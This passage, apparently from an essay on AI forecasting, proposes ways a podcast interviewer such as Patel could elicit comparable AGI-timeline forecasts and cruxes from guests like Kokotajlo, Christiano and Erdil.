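An interviewer could borrow the useful parts of these methods without turning a conversation into a survey, starting by sending guests a written definition of the event and asking for their forecasts before recording. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also shifted considerably depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. Christiano gave Patel probabilities for particular years, and Erdil gave a year, so their answers would be hard to compare even if they had been forecasting the same event. Asking every guest both questions would solve this.

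Guests should also say in advance which result would change their forecast, how likely they think it is and what their new date would be. The best results to ask about are ones the two sides predict differently. Patel and Kokotajlo gave similar dates for AI doing a small firm's taxes but disagreed about how soon human-like learning on the job would follow. An interviewer could ask both for the chance that this learning arrives within 12 months of AI doing the taxes. Their answers should be far apart, and we would know who was closer a year after the first event instead of in 2032.

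One of the best things about Patel's show is that he brings one guest's arguments to another, but he could let the first guest check the wording. Kokotajlo would probably have restored the difficulty of training for discovery and corrected the poll figure. He could also have supplied a question for Erdil and Besiroglu, and they could have sent one back. For an anecdote such as the researcher's lunch, the host could write down the numbers at the time and ask how many hours the person works and how often the larger saving applies.

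Patel, the host, argued against both camps in April 2025 and published his own timelines in June, so listeners can't tell whether either interview changed his mind. If he had also recorded his probability of an intelligence explosion before and after each one, we could at least see which guests persuaded the person who had questioned both sides most closely.
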